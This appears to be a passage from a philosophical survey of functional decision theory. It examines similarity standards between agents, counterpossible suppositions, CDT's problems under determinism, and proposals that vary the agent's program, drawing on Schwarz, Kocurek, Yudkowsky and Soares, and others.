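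For FDT, it may be better to ask only which differences in the circuit's output affect the payoffs. Fresco and colleagues describe the circuit driving a robotic arm, which rises to between 45 and 90 degrees on a medium output and above 90 degrees on a high one. Suppose the arm presses a button marked "cooperate" if it reaches high enough. One medium input is enough to press the button if it is at 60 degrees, but both inputs have to be high if it is at 100 degrees. The button's position determines which outputs count as cooperating, whatever the circuit's history.

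This answers the question of grouping but not of similarity. Suppose the agent's button is at 60 degrees, her twin's is at 100, and their circuits are identical. They both cooperate if both inputs are high and both defect if both are low, but they choose differently if the inputs are medium. Although we know exactly what each of them computes, we still don't know whether, when both inputs are high, the twin would have defected if the agent's function had returned "defect".

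### Did the father compute the same function?

In Schwarz's example Procreation, what FDT recommends depends on the standard for sameness. An agent is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that he would never have existed. He would much rather exist miserably than not exist, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position would stay childless and have a much better life.

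The strength of the dependence matters here as it did for the twins. Suppose the agent values a childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 80, and never existing at 0. Let *f* be the probability that his father would have had no children if the agent's function returned "stay childless", and assume that his father would certainly have had him if it returned "have children". Staying childless is then worth (1 − *f*) × 100, and having children is worth 80. FDT recommends having children only if *f* is above 0.2.

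Under a strict standard, *f* could easily be 0. It isn't enough that father and son both follow FDT, because the theory returns different acts for different inputs. In the formula Levinstein and Soares use, the son supposes a different value for FDT(P, G). But his father had other beliefs, and so a different probability function P and probably a different graph G. The strict standard leaves open whether the father's output would differ if the son's did.

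Schwarz stipulates that the agent and his father faced the exact same choice, so perhaps their inputs were the same when described from the chooser's point of view, as the twins' were. But then the father must also have believed that his own father faced this choice and followed FDT, the grandfather must have believed the same of his father, and so on. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that this makes the story inconsistent, because the line has to start with someone whose existence didn't depend on FDT. That ancestor would have had no reason to make himself miserable, so he would have had no children, and the agent would not exist.

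Schwarz replied that he never meant the predictions and matches in his cases to be certain. If the father's choice only probably matches the son's, nothing impossible has to happen for the agent to exist. The line could also have started with an ancestor who followed FDT and wrongly believed that his own father had. His input could then be the same as his descendants', and FDT would have given him the same recommendation. The regress is therefore a problem only if the match is perfect and everyone in the line has accurate beliefs.

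In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn objects that the case is unfair because it punishes agents for following FDT rather than for what they decide. Heighn argues that because the father follows FDT, the best an FDT agent can do is have children. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid answers that such agents could do better by following CDT and staying childless. Heighn replies that the agents could choose only whether to have children, not which theory to follow.

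Heighn's complaint has some merit. If the CDT agent's father had also followed CDT, he would have stayed childless, and the agent would never have been born. But Schwarz can give both agents a father who followed FDT, and then the CDT agent does better. Both Heighn and Schwarz also assume that the father's choice depends on what the son's function returns, which the strict standard leaves open.

A defender of FDT could therefore avoid Schwarz's conclusion by requiring the two instances to compute the same function on the same input. Most fathers would then be too different from their sons for the dependence to hold, so FDT would recommend staying childless. But the same standard would exclude a predictor with a good but inexact model of the agent, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes. A standard loose enough to include that predictor may also include a father who reasoned in much the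 same way about much the same choice.

A defender might separate the two cases by saying that the predictor built her model to track the agent's choice, while the father wasn't trying to track anyone's. That difference would be principled, and it fits the idea that a system's job determines what it computes. But twins aren't trying to track each other either, so a defender who relied on this difference would lose the argument for cooperating with an imperfect twin.

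## Supposing that a function had given a different output

FDT faces a difficulty even when the other instance is an exact copy, because a function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's decision function returns one-boxing on her input in Newcomb's problem, it could not have returned two-boxing on that input, just as 6288 and 1048 could not have added up to 7337. So when she considers taking both boxes, she is supposing something impossible. Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from such a supposition a counterpossible.

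Yudkowsky and Soares know of no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if it were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent doesn't need to evaluate every counterpossible. She only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function returned something else. People already answer such questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

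The comparison with mathematicians helps less than it seems to. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so someone who supposes it is false may well be supposing something true. An FDT agent is in the same position while she is still working out what her function returns. But Yudkowsky and Soares want her to be able to say what would have happened if the function had returned two-boxing even after she has worked it out and is almost certain that she is a one-boxer.

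They would like an operator called "true" that takes any mathematical sentence and revises the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario where the sentence holds. For example, it could give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis, another unproved conjecture, would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so their formula requires a graph that already shows what depends on what.

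### When anything follows

One of Schwarz's three worries about these suppositions comes from proofs by contradiction. If there were a largest prime, then multiplying all the primes together and adding one would give a number that none of them divides. That number would be prime, and it would be larger than the largest prime. Mathematicians accept each of these claims because it follows from the supposition, and they keep accepting such claims until they reach an outright contradiction.

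In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent's suppositions worked as they do in these proofs, she could conclude that box B would have been empty if her function had returned two-boxing. She could also conclude that it would have contained a million dollars and, as Schwarz adds, a round square. She could derive any value for two-boxing, so FDT would not recommend any action.

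Some reasoning from mathematical falsehoods works differently. It sounds true that if 7 had divided 1327, the calculator that checks 1327 for small factors would have reported that 1327 is not prime. It sounds false that the calculator would then have reported that 1327 is prime, yet in standard logic both consequences follow. So there seems to be some way of supposing a mathematical falsehood without everything following from it, and a defender of FDT has to explain what it is.

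Yudkowsky and Soares offer a partial answer. They regard the agent's hypothetical scenarios as tools for evaluating acts, like notes on scratch paper, and not as descriptions of possible worlds. She can cross out "one box" in her notes, write "two boxes" and correct the entries that depend on it without writing down everything that follows logically. But she needs a rule for which entries to correct, and standard logic can't provide one because it would let her change any entry in any way.

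The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes to exploit the problem instead. If everything follows from supposing that FDT returns two-boxing, but not from supposing that it returns one-boxing, the agent can discard two-boxing because it leads to contradictions, and choose one-boxing. The post presents this as speculative and likely to fail. One flaw is that any output would pass the test. If a decision function returned two-boxing, the contradictions would come from supposing that it returned one-boxing, so the agent would discard one-boxing and take both boxes. At best, she would learn from the test what her function returns, when she wanted to know what it should return.

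### Probabilities after an impossible supposition

Schwarz also doubts that an agent who supposes something impossible still has coherent probabilities. While she supposes that her function returns two-boxing, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since if she were unsure whether 0 equals 1, we couldn't say what else she should believe. But arithmetic entails that her function returns one-boxing, and under the rules of probability, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. So she should give one-boxing probability 1 because it follows from arithmetic, and two-boxing probability 1 because she is supposing it. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to at most 1 because the function can't return both.

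This matters partly because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem from Joyce's 1999 book on CDT also covers FDT. This representation theorem derives expected-utility maximization from more basic axioms about an agent's preferences and judgments of likelihood. Joyce left open how the agent should suppose that she performs an act, so his theorem covers both EDT and CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares extend it to FDT on the grounds that FDT differs from CDT only in the part he left open.

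Schwarz replies that the theorem requires suppositions to keep the agent's probabilities coherent and to make the act being evaluated certain. FDT breaks the second requirement in blackmail cases, where the scenario that favours refusing is one in which nobody makes a demand to refuse. Schwarz thinks FDT could do without a representation theorem, and objects mainly to the claim that it has one. Still, without such a theorem, FDT lacks a general argument for maximizing expected utility that its rivals have.

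Kocurek answers the charge of incoherence by distinguishing the "not" used to state the rules of probability from the "not" used by the person whose beliefs are being described. Intuitionist logicians don't accept "A or not A" as a general law, so one of them may be less than certain of it for some unproved A. She doesn't violate the rules of probability, because a theorist describing her beliefs states those rules with his own classical "not", and in his language A either holds in a given scenario or doesn't.

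We can describe the FDT agent the same way by treating each scenario she considers as a list of sentences she takes to be true. When she supposes something impossible, she may assign all her probability to a scenario whose list contains both "my function returns one-boxing" and "my function does not return one-boxing". In her own language, a contradiction then has probability 1. But the theorist asks only whether "my function returns one-boxing" is on the list. The probability that it is on the list is 1 and the probability that it isn't is 0, so the theorist's probabilities sum to 1.

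Kocurek's reply seems right, but the coherence it secures is weak. It allows a scenario's list to contain both "box B is full" and "box B is empty", and then the agent still can't say what two-boxing is worth. The reply also doesn't answer Schwarz's point about blackmail, because that point doesn't depend on the supposition's being impossible. A defender could try applying Joyce's theorem to the function's outputs instead of to acts. This would meet one of the theorem's conditions, because "my function returns 'refuse'" is certain on the supposition that it does. She would still have to show that the other conditions hold for outputs.

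### How far the change spreads

Schwarz's remaining worry is whether an agent can suppose a different output in one problem while holding fixed what her function returns in others. This question already came up with Egan's psychopath button. Philosophers understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event went differently at a particular time. Supposing a different output is harder to understand, because the supposition covers every occasion on which anything computes the function.

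Suppose an agent is going to play two games, each with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One is the usual Newcomb's problem. In the other, box A still contains $1,000, but the most that box B can contain is $500. Taken alone, the small game favours taking both boxes:

one-boxing: 0.99 × $500 = $495

two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,500 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,005

If she holds fixed that her function returns one-boxing in the usual game, she takes both boxes in the small one. But suppose her function's output can't change in one game without changing in the other. One-boxing in both games is then worth $495 + $990,000 = $990,495, while two-boxing in both is worth $1,005 + $11,000 = $12,005. She would therefore leave the $1,000 in the small game, where leaving it gains her nothing, because one-boxing is better in the usual game.

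A defender of FDT will presumably want to hold the other output fixed, but can't hold every other output fixed, because a predictor's model of the agent will usually have some details wrong. The predictor may have modelled the agent as drinking coffee that morning when she drank tea. Strictly speaking, the model then runs the agent's function on a different input from hers. If supposing a different output on her own input leaves the outputs on all other inputs unchanged, the forecast stays the same, and an FDT agent should take both boxes even in the usual game.

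Sums raise the same question. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. On the most literal reading, all the numerals and symbols keep their usual meanings. Subtracting 7336 from both sides then gives 0 ≠ 0, and it soon follows that no number equals itself. Another reading changes only the notation, so that everything to the right of an equals sign is in base sixteen and the correct total is written 1CA8. The other three readings affect other sums in different ways, which is easier to see if we suppose the total had been 7337.

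| What is different | 6288 + 1048 | 6288 + 1049 | 5000 + 1048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7336 | 7337 | 6048 |
| "+" has an exception for this one pair of numbers | 7337 | 7337 | 6048 |
| "+" stands for an operation that always gives one more than the sum | 7337 | 7338 | 6049 |
| "1048" stands for the number 1049 | 7337 | 7337 | 6049 |

The last three rows give the same answer for any calculator that adds 6288 and 1048, which may be why the two-calculator example seems so clear. Their answers differ for calculators doing neighbouring sums, and the predictor who got the agent's breakfast wrong is like one of those calculators.

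The post raises the same question about FDT. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, what changes when we suppose that it recommends two-boxing? If FDT has an exception for this exact input, the model that drank coffee still takes one box, and the agent has no reason to leave the thousand. If FDT uses some other procedure that favours two-boxing in general, the model's choice changes, but so do the agent's choices in other games. If "FDT" is the name of a different theory, nothing about the agent or the predictor has changed. FDT needs a change that affects a slightly inaccurate model of the agent in this game but not her choices in other games, and none of these readings gives a reason for that limit.

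### Three accounts of counterpossibles

Kocurek sorts existing accounts of counterpossibles into three families. To compare them, suppose that the agent's function in fact returns one-boxing and box B is full. FDT requires that box B would have been empty if her function had returned two-boxing.

Similarity accounts start from the usual analysis of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On that analysis, "if A had been true, C would have been true" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours among those where A holds. If A is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so every conditional that begins with A is trivially true, including "if A had been true, box B would have contained a round square." Similarity accounts avoid this by adding impossible worlds, where a mathematical falsehood can hold without everything else holding too. A world with a round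 square in box B is much less like ours than a world where the box is empty, so we can ignore it.

Choosing between two less exotic worlds is harder. In the empty-box world, the function and the predictor's model both return two-boxing, and the predictor has left box B empty. This world preserves the rule that working instances of a function match it. In the full-box world, the function returns two-boxing, but the model still returns one-boxing and the million is in box B. Lewis's own ranking favours this world because it gives great weight to an exact match with the actual past, and everything before the choice happens here as it actually did. Levinstein and Soares's lock-step requirement selects the empty-box world if the model is an exact copy, but then the requirement determines the choice and the ranking adds little.

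Grounding accounts instead extend causal graphs. Grounding is the relation between two facts when one holds in virtue of the other, as a set exists in virtue of its members. These accounts give necessary facts their own nodes in the graph, so that someone can set the value of such a node directly and follow the arrows to see what changes. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for Newcomb's problem already works this way. Contradictions such as round squares do not arise, because the agent updates only the nodes the arrows lead to and does not consider what else follows from her supposition.

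The verdict then depends on which arrows we draw. Suppose the agent's function scores each option and returns the one with the higher score, and the predictor works out the same scores to forecast the agent's choice. If we draw an arrow from the function's output to the forecast, setting the output to "two-boxing" empties the box. But if we instead draw separate arrows from the scores to the output and to the forecast, setting the output changes neither the scores nor the forecast, so the agent should take both boxes.

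Observation can't show which of these graphs is correct. An experimenter can test whether a barometer needle affects rain by moving it, but she can't make a function return a different output on the same input to see whether the forecast changes. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves are unsure whether anyone can satisfactorily construct the graphs they need within Pearl's framework.

Kocurek developed the third kind of account with Ethan Jerzak. On their view, supposing something impossible changes what our words mean. Someone who says "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" may just be using "planet" in a wider sense for that sentence, without imagining any change in the solar system. Similarly, an agent can suppose that her function returns two-boxing by letting the function's name stand for a different function that returns two-boxing on this input. That function is an ordinary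 mathematical object, so she doesn't need impossible worlds.

On this view, she evaluates a counterpossible by pairing an interpretation of its words with a possible world so that the supposition comes out true, then checking whether the consequence is true as well. One such pair combines the new meaning with a world where she and the predictor's model both compute the other function and box B is empty. Another combines the same meaning with the actual world, where the box is full. Both pairs make the supposition true, so she still has to decide which one to use.

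Kocurek argues that this view at least explains how we can know counterpossibles, since we can all consider other ways of interpreting words. He accepts that it is incomplete. People use only a few of the many possible reinterpretations, and which ones are reasonable depends on the context. He also doubts that any one similarity ranking or graph works in every case, and suggests developing them for particular applications. Artificial agents might even learn which ones earn the most utility, though he would prefer an account of how an agent should assess these conditionals. (He argues separately that an agent who doesn't know which function she computes can avoid the impossible supposition altogether.)

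Kocurek and Jerzak also showed that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, their view and the impossible-worlds approach yield the same logic. So an FDT agent can use either without changing which inferences are valid, but the logic doesn't help her choose between the empty box and the full one.

### Whether CDT supposes the impossible too

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature settle what an agent will do, so only one of her options can happen, yet a CDT agent imagines performing the others. They argue that any principled objection to saying that an FDT agent controls her function's output also applies to saying that a deterministic CDT agent controls her act. They conclude that both theories use impossible hypothetical scenarios, and that the difference is practical, because the FDT agent ends up richer.

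These impossibilities differ in an important way, though. Given its initial state and the laws of nature, a working calculator that shows 7336 couldn't have shown 7337. But it might have shown 7337 if one of its parts had been loose, and a loose part involves no contradiction. Similarly, if an agent takes one box, her taking both would conflict only with the actual past and laws taken together. But if her function in fact returns one-boxing on this input, it couldn't have returned two-boxing, whatever the past and the laws were like.

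Yudkowsky and Soares said that causal theorists ask us to imagine an agent's act changing while her decision function's behaviour stays fixed. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, quotes Schwarz's denial. When he asks what would happen if she took one box, he imagines a scenario where her decision function outputs one-boxing. That scenario is possible if she might have computed a different function, as people presumably might. He adds that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms all formulated CDT without impossible suppositions about ordinary options, and that Pearl's version plausibly doesn't need them either.

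Pearl restricts his account of counterfactuals to deterministic domains. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), this is partly because he thinks counterfactuals can't be defined without determinism, a view the paper argues against. In Pearl's models, background conditions and a set of equations determine the value of every other variable, including the agent's act. An intervention replaces the equation for the act with a chosen value. The result may conflict with the original equations, but it is still logically possible, because an equation about how someone behaves might have been false.

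The 2026 essay also argues that FDT would be worse off even if CDT did involve something impossible. FDT has to specify how other mathematical functions would differ if the agent's function did, and the essay holds that there is no fact about this. It concludes that FDT gives no recommendation even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor is running an exact simulation. This objection doesn't apply to exact copies, and neither did MacAskill's. With a near copy there are two functions, and the agent has to ask how one necessary truth would vary with another. This is like asking what 6288 + 1049 would be if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. The rival readings of that supposition show that several answers are possible, but they don't show that there is no answer. Context often settles what we mean by an ordinary counterfactual, and it might do so here, but defenders of FDT haven't explained how.

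### Betting on the laws of nature

Causal decision theory (CDT) faces a related problem about determinism. McNamara (2024) explains in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* that the standard theory of counterfactuals has an odd implication under deterministic laws: if someone had chosen differently, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Usually neither difference affects what the person stands to gain. But Sandgren and Williamson (2020) report in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that CDT is under growing pressure from deterministic cases where it seems to go badly wrong.

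Some of these cases come from Ahmed. Adam Elga has turned them into a formal dilemma, which *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) sets out. An agent is confident that a certain deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature. In one problem, she bets on the theory by raising her hand and against it by keeping her hand down. It seems obvious that she should raise it. In another, she gets a million dollars if the state of the distant past, under the theory, guarantees that she raises her hand. She gets an extra thousand for keeping it down. This is a version of Newcomb's problem with the laws as the predictor, so a causal decision theorist thinks she should keep her hand down.

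Let D stand for the theory and H for the claim about the distant past. Elga assumes that the agent gives contradictory combinations zero probability, even under a supposition. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true, so on the supposition that she raises it, H is at least as probable as D. If she keeps her hand down and D is true, H must be false, so on that supposition H is at most as probable as the falsity of D. For example, if she stays 90% confident of D on both suppositions, H is at least 90% probable if she raises her hand and at most 10% probable if she doesn't. The million then gives her a strong reason to raise it, although H is about the distant past.

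She can't get round this by adjusting the numbers. For her to prefer the extra thousand however small it is compared with the million, H must be no more probable if she raises her hand than if she doesn't. Putting these requirements together gives

P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D),

where P↑ is her probability on the supposition that she raises her hand and P↓ on the supposition that she keeps it down. But betting on the theory is better than betting against it only if P↑(D) is greater than P↓(not D). So no single set of probabilities supports both of the choices a causal theorist wants.

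One way out is to give some probability to a contradiction, such as the combination of D, H and the agent's keeping her hand down. Critics of FDT object to this kind of supposition. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, says that he once suggested using impossible worlds here, and that Williamson and Sandgren later developed the same proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares's counter-charge therefore has some force, at least against causal theorists who give contradictions some probability.

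Cian Dorr holds that in a deterministic world the past would have been different if we had chosen differently, even though we don't cause it to be different. With his counterfactuals, CDT recommends betting on the true laws. Schwarz finds this hard to reconcile with the idea behind CDT. If an act would not cause a desirable past, it is unclear why the act is good just because that past would have obtained if the agent had done it. He now leans towards saying that CDT recommends nothing in these cases, because the suppositions they require are undefined.

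Fusco instead rejects Elga's assumption that the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. As in Death in Damascus, a CDT agent's probabilities shift while she deliberates. In Fusco's example, an agent who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast the agent would go. An agent who starts 75% confident that she will stay values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. This makes her more inclined to stay, which makes staying look even better.

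Suppose that this agent, with the same initial confidence, faces a different predictor, who has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she forecast that the agent would stay. In either case, $5 is waiting in Secaucus. Going is worth $5 more whatever the forecast was, so the agent goes, and becomes increasingly sure that the predictor forecast that she would. She starts with the same probabilities in both problems but ends with different ones, staying in the first problem and going in the second. Fusco argues that Elga's proof rules out making both choices with the same final probabilities, and that CDT doesn't require an agent to do so.

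Whichever of these answers is best, the problem arises for CDT only when an agent's payoff depends on the laws of nature or on the exact state of the distant past. A causal theorist who says that the supposition is undefined therefore gives up CDT's advice only about some very unusual bets. In FDT, evaluating any option other than the recommended one requires supposing that a function returned an output it did not return. A functional decision theorist who said that this supposition is undefined would have no way to compare options.

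## Definitions that vary the agent's program

A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, but which program an agent runs is contingent. A calculator that adds, for example, could have been built with a chip that multiplies. Several writers have therefore proposed that an agent should hold the mathematical facts fixed and ask what would have happened if she had run a different program. That supposition is possible, so she could evaluate her options without a theory of counterpossibles.

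### Choosing a function from a list

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a theory of this kind, which they call FDT′, in 2017. An FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output, while an FDT′ agent asks what would happen if she made her decisions with a different function. The FDT′ agent goes through a list of functions, works out how well she would do with each, and acts as the best one would. Her own function, *d*, carries out this search and isn't on the list.

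The argument against FDT′ uses Newcomb's problem. The predictor forecasts what *d* will return. Suppose the agent considers a function *f* that takes one box. If she only imagines herself running *f*, the predictor she imagines has still examined *d*, so the forecast needn't match what *f* does. To make it match, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* treats it as behaving like *f*. She is then back to asking how a fixed function would have behaved if it had behaved differently.

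This argument works if the agent imagines swapping *d* for *f* after the predictor has left. But she could imagine that she had been running *f* all along. The predictor would then have examined *f*, forecast that it would take one box, and filled box B. That scenario requires a different past but no change to mathematics. One-boxing and two-boxing have the same values in it as in FDT. The 2017 argument therefore doesn't show that a theory varying the agent's program needs counterpossibles.

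FDT′ has another flaw, shown by a different case in the same paper. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and a reliable predictor who rewards only agents who follow this rule. Suppose the reward is $1,000,000, and the agent has to choose between an apple, worth nothing to her, and a banknote worth $1,000. An FDT′ agent notices that she would be rich if she had always followed the alphabetical rule, so she takes the apple, as the rule would. But the predictor examined her actual function, which searches a list, and pays her nothing. An FDT agent keeps her function fixed, sees that neither output would earn the reward, and takes the banknote.

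Supposing that the agent runs a different program can change things that don't depend on her choice. A commenter on *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, a forum post about agents that can read their own code, suggests a way to avoid this. To evaluate another action, the agent imagines code exactly like her own except that it returns that action in this situation.

### The kind of agent who chooses the act

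Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses the act, which also doesn't require her to suppose any change in mathematics. Agents of that kind might not follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT and stays certain whatever she supposes. He presumes they have a reason, but says they don't give it.

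This supposition is enough for Newcomb's problem and blackmail, provided the agent regards her kind as a lasting trait. If she were the kind who takes one box, she would already have been that kind when the predictor examined her. If she were the kind who refuses to pay, the blackmailer would probably have left her alone.

Schwarz's supposition gives a different answer from FDT in Procreation, the case of the son whose father followed FDT. Schwarz objects that FDT considers more than the effects of an agent's own dispositions. Under FDT, the son has to suppose that FDT in general recommends staying childless, which affects his father too. If he supposes only that he himself is disposed to stay childless, his father still had a son, so he can stay childless without worrying that he would never have existed. Schwarz's supposition thus avoids one of FDT's strangest recommendations, but only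 by ignoring the link between two people who reason in the same way.

### Two readings of "my decision algorithm"

Kocurek reaches a similar proposal by considering an ambiguity. Suppose 41 wins a lottery, and someone says the winning number could have been even. She is right if she means that another number could have won, but wrong if she means that 41 could have been even. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto* and the second *de re*.

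"If my decision algorithm had recommended two-boxing" is ambiguous. Read *de dicto*, "my decision algorithm" refers in each possible world to whatever algorithm the agent runs there. She is then supposing that she runs an algorithm that recommends two-boxing, which could easily have been true. Read *de re*, the phrase always refers to the algorithm she actually runs. If that algorithm in fact recommends one-boxing, she is supposing something impossible. FDT's proponents use the *de re* reading when they state their theory.

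Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough to give the desired verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. It also suits people better, because most of us don't know which function represents the way we decide. Someone with this uncertainty should spread her confidence over several algorithms, and the *de dicto* reading lets the uncertainty affect how she values her options. The consequences of one particular function having a different output matter only if she is certain that the function is hers.

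The two readings are nearly equivalent for an agent who meets what Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. She meets this condition if she would still be certain that she runs her actual algorithm, both when she supposes that whatever algorithm she runs recommends some act and when she supposes that her actual algorithm recommends it.

People rarely meet this condition. When a cautious investor imagines having put all her savings into one company, she imagines having been more reckless, rather than imagining that her cautious way of thinking led her to do it. Kocurek allows that someone might learn her algorithm from years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A decision theorist might also be so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would use it whatever it recommended. He thinks the condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code, and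 notes that FDT was originally developed for such agents.

Access to the code alone isn't enough, however. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and confirms that A returns X given the robot's observations. The robot still wants to say that it could have taken action Y. According to the post, if it had taken Y, its source code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would never have read that its code was A. The post calls this approach "policy-dependent source code", where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible series of observations.

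A robot can be certain of its actual code and still give up that certainty when it supposes that it acted differently. Kocurek's condition concerns both what an agent knows and what she holds fixed when she supposes something. Designers who give an artificial agent access to its code still have to decide whether it should hold that code fixed when it reasons about acting differently.

### A designer who writes the code

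A 2020 forum proposal treats decision theory as entirely about which source code an agent should run. On this view, FDT is what CDT recommends to someone who chooses the code before the agent meets a predictor. Under the proposal's definition, a prediction subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that a choice of her source code could not break.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes CDT, EDT and FDT as differing over which non-causal correlations matter when evaluating a decision. The proposed definition is a test for finding those correlations. To apply it, we can imagine a designer who writes the agent's code and then sends the agent into the world.

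Suppose a predictor runs a copy of the agent's code. If the designer writes a program that takes one box, the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and if the program takes both, it forecasts two-boxing. The forecast matches the program's choice whatever code the designer writes, so the forecast depends on the agent. With a lesion, by contrast, the designer could write a program that smokes and install it in agents with and without the lesion. Smoking would then no longer be evidence of the lesion, so the cancer doesn't depend on the agent. A forecast based on eye colour doesn't depend on the agent either, for the same reason.

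The proposal presents its definition as an improvement on the 2017 one for predictors who use historical data. A predictor might watch how an agent behaves in various games and make a good guess about her code without ever computing her decision function. If the designer had written different code, the agent would have behaved differently in those games, and the predictor would have made a different forecast. The proposal treats this case as falling outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition.

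A critic on the same forum replied with an example in which the predictor looks at the agent's last 100 games and forecasts one-boxing if and only if she took one box in more than half of them. The record consists of earlier outputs of the agent's decision function, even though the predictor doesn't model the agent. If the function returns one-boxing, she took one box in all 100 games and now gets $1,000,000. If it returns two-boxing, she took both boxes every time and now gets $1,000. The 2017 definition therefore already covers the case, as long as we include the effects of the function's instances.

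The critic knew of no decision problem that the new definition covered and the old one didn't. The author mostly conceded, saying that he had accidentally criticised something closer to MacAskill's version of the definition. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares had never given an example showing the minimum their relation requires.

The critic also noted that an FDT agent who understood this predictor could exploit it by taking one box slightly more than half the time. Box B would then be full in every game, and she would win almost $1,000,500 on average. But this strategy requires her to return different outputs in different games, which undermines the argument that her present choice settles the other 100. Suppose she has taken one box 100 times and has one game left. If her function can return two-boxing in this game alone, the forecast is still one-boxing, and she should take both boxes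 for $1,001,000.

The new definition doesn't settle this case either, because the answer depends on which programs the designer can choose from. A program that takes one box 100 times and both boxes on the 101st would break the correlation between the agent's record and what she does next, but no program that treats every game alike would. The proposal's author thought that an agent who can change her strategy shouldn't regard the forecast as depending on her. The critic agreed that neither definition would give full dependence in such a case. An agent using the new definition still has to decide which differences in her program to consider, just as an FDT agent has to decide how far a different output in one problem would spread to others.

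If the designer can write any code, the best code may not follow FDT. Schwarz points out that someone who wanted agents to cooperate with their twins could build CDT agents who care about other people. In his version of the twin case, two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A CDT agent who minds her twin's years in prison as much as her own never does worse by staying silent. The proposal therefore isolates a theory of choice only if it holds agents' preferences fixed and excludes predictors who reward particular programs, such as the one who pays agents who choose alphabetically.

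Several commenters objected that people don't choose their source code. If an agent did choose it, some earlier code would have had to make that choice, and so on. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it avoids this regress, because the agent only determines what her function returns and never chooses which function to have. A defender of the new definition can reply that nobody needs to be a designer to ask which correlations a designer's choice would break. That seems fair, but then the definition no longer explains why an agent who didn't write her own code should care about the answer.

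### Twins who share a program

The test for each of these proposals is whether, under it, an agent should still cooperate with her twin. Under the lock-step requirement in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent cooperates with any twin who computes her function on the same input, whatever the twin's history. The three cases Kocurek uses to support the *de dicto* reading don't include the twin dilemma.

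Varying the agent's program is a harder case. When calculators in Paris and Tokyo compute the same sum, both displays would have been different if the sum had been different. But if the Paris calculator had run a different program, the Tokyo display would have stayed the same.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examined the agent's program, so the forecast would have been different if she had always run a program that takes both boxes. But an agent's twin didn't get her program by examining the agent's. As with the calculators, the probability *p* that the agent assigns to her twin cooperating therefore stays the same whichever program she imagines having always run. Cooperating is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects, as a CDT agent would.

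She should cooperate if she knows her twin is a copy made from her, because if she had been running a different program when someone copied her, the copy would have been different too. But if she knows she is the copy, she should defect, because a different program in her would have left the original unchanged. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, cooperating is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,000. FDT, by contrast, recommends the same choice whether she is the original or the copy.

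The case is more complicated if one factory wrote a program and installed it in both twins. The agent then has to consider why her program would have been different. A mistake while installing it in her would not have affected her twin. If the factory had designed another program, both of them would have run it. Let *g* be the probability that the difference would have come from the shared design. Her twin's probability of cooperating is then higher by *g* when she imagines running a program that cooperates than when she imagines one that defects. She should cooperate when *g* is above 0.001.

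Policy-dependent source code traces a difference in the agent's program back to earlier causes. In the discussion under *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, its defender says that a robot that finds its code is B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B. Something earlier would also have been different, such as a random event or the initial state of the universe.

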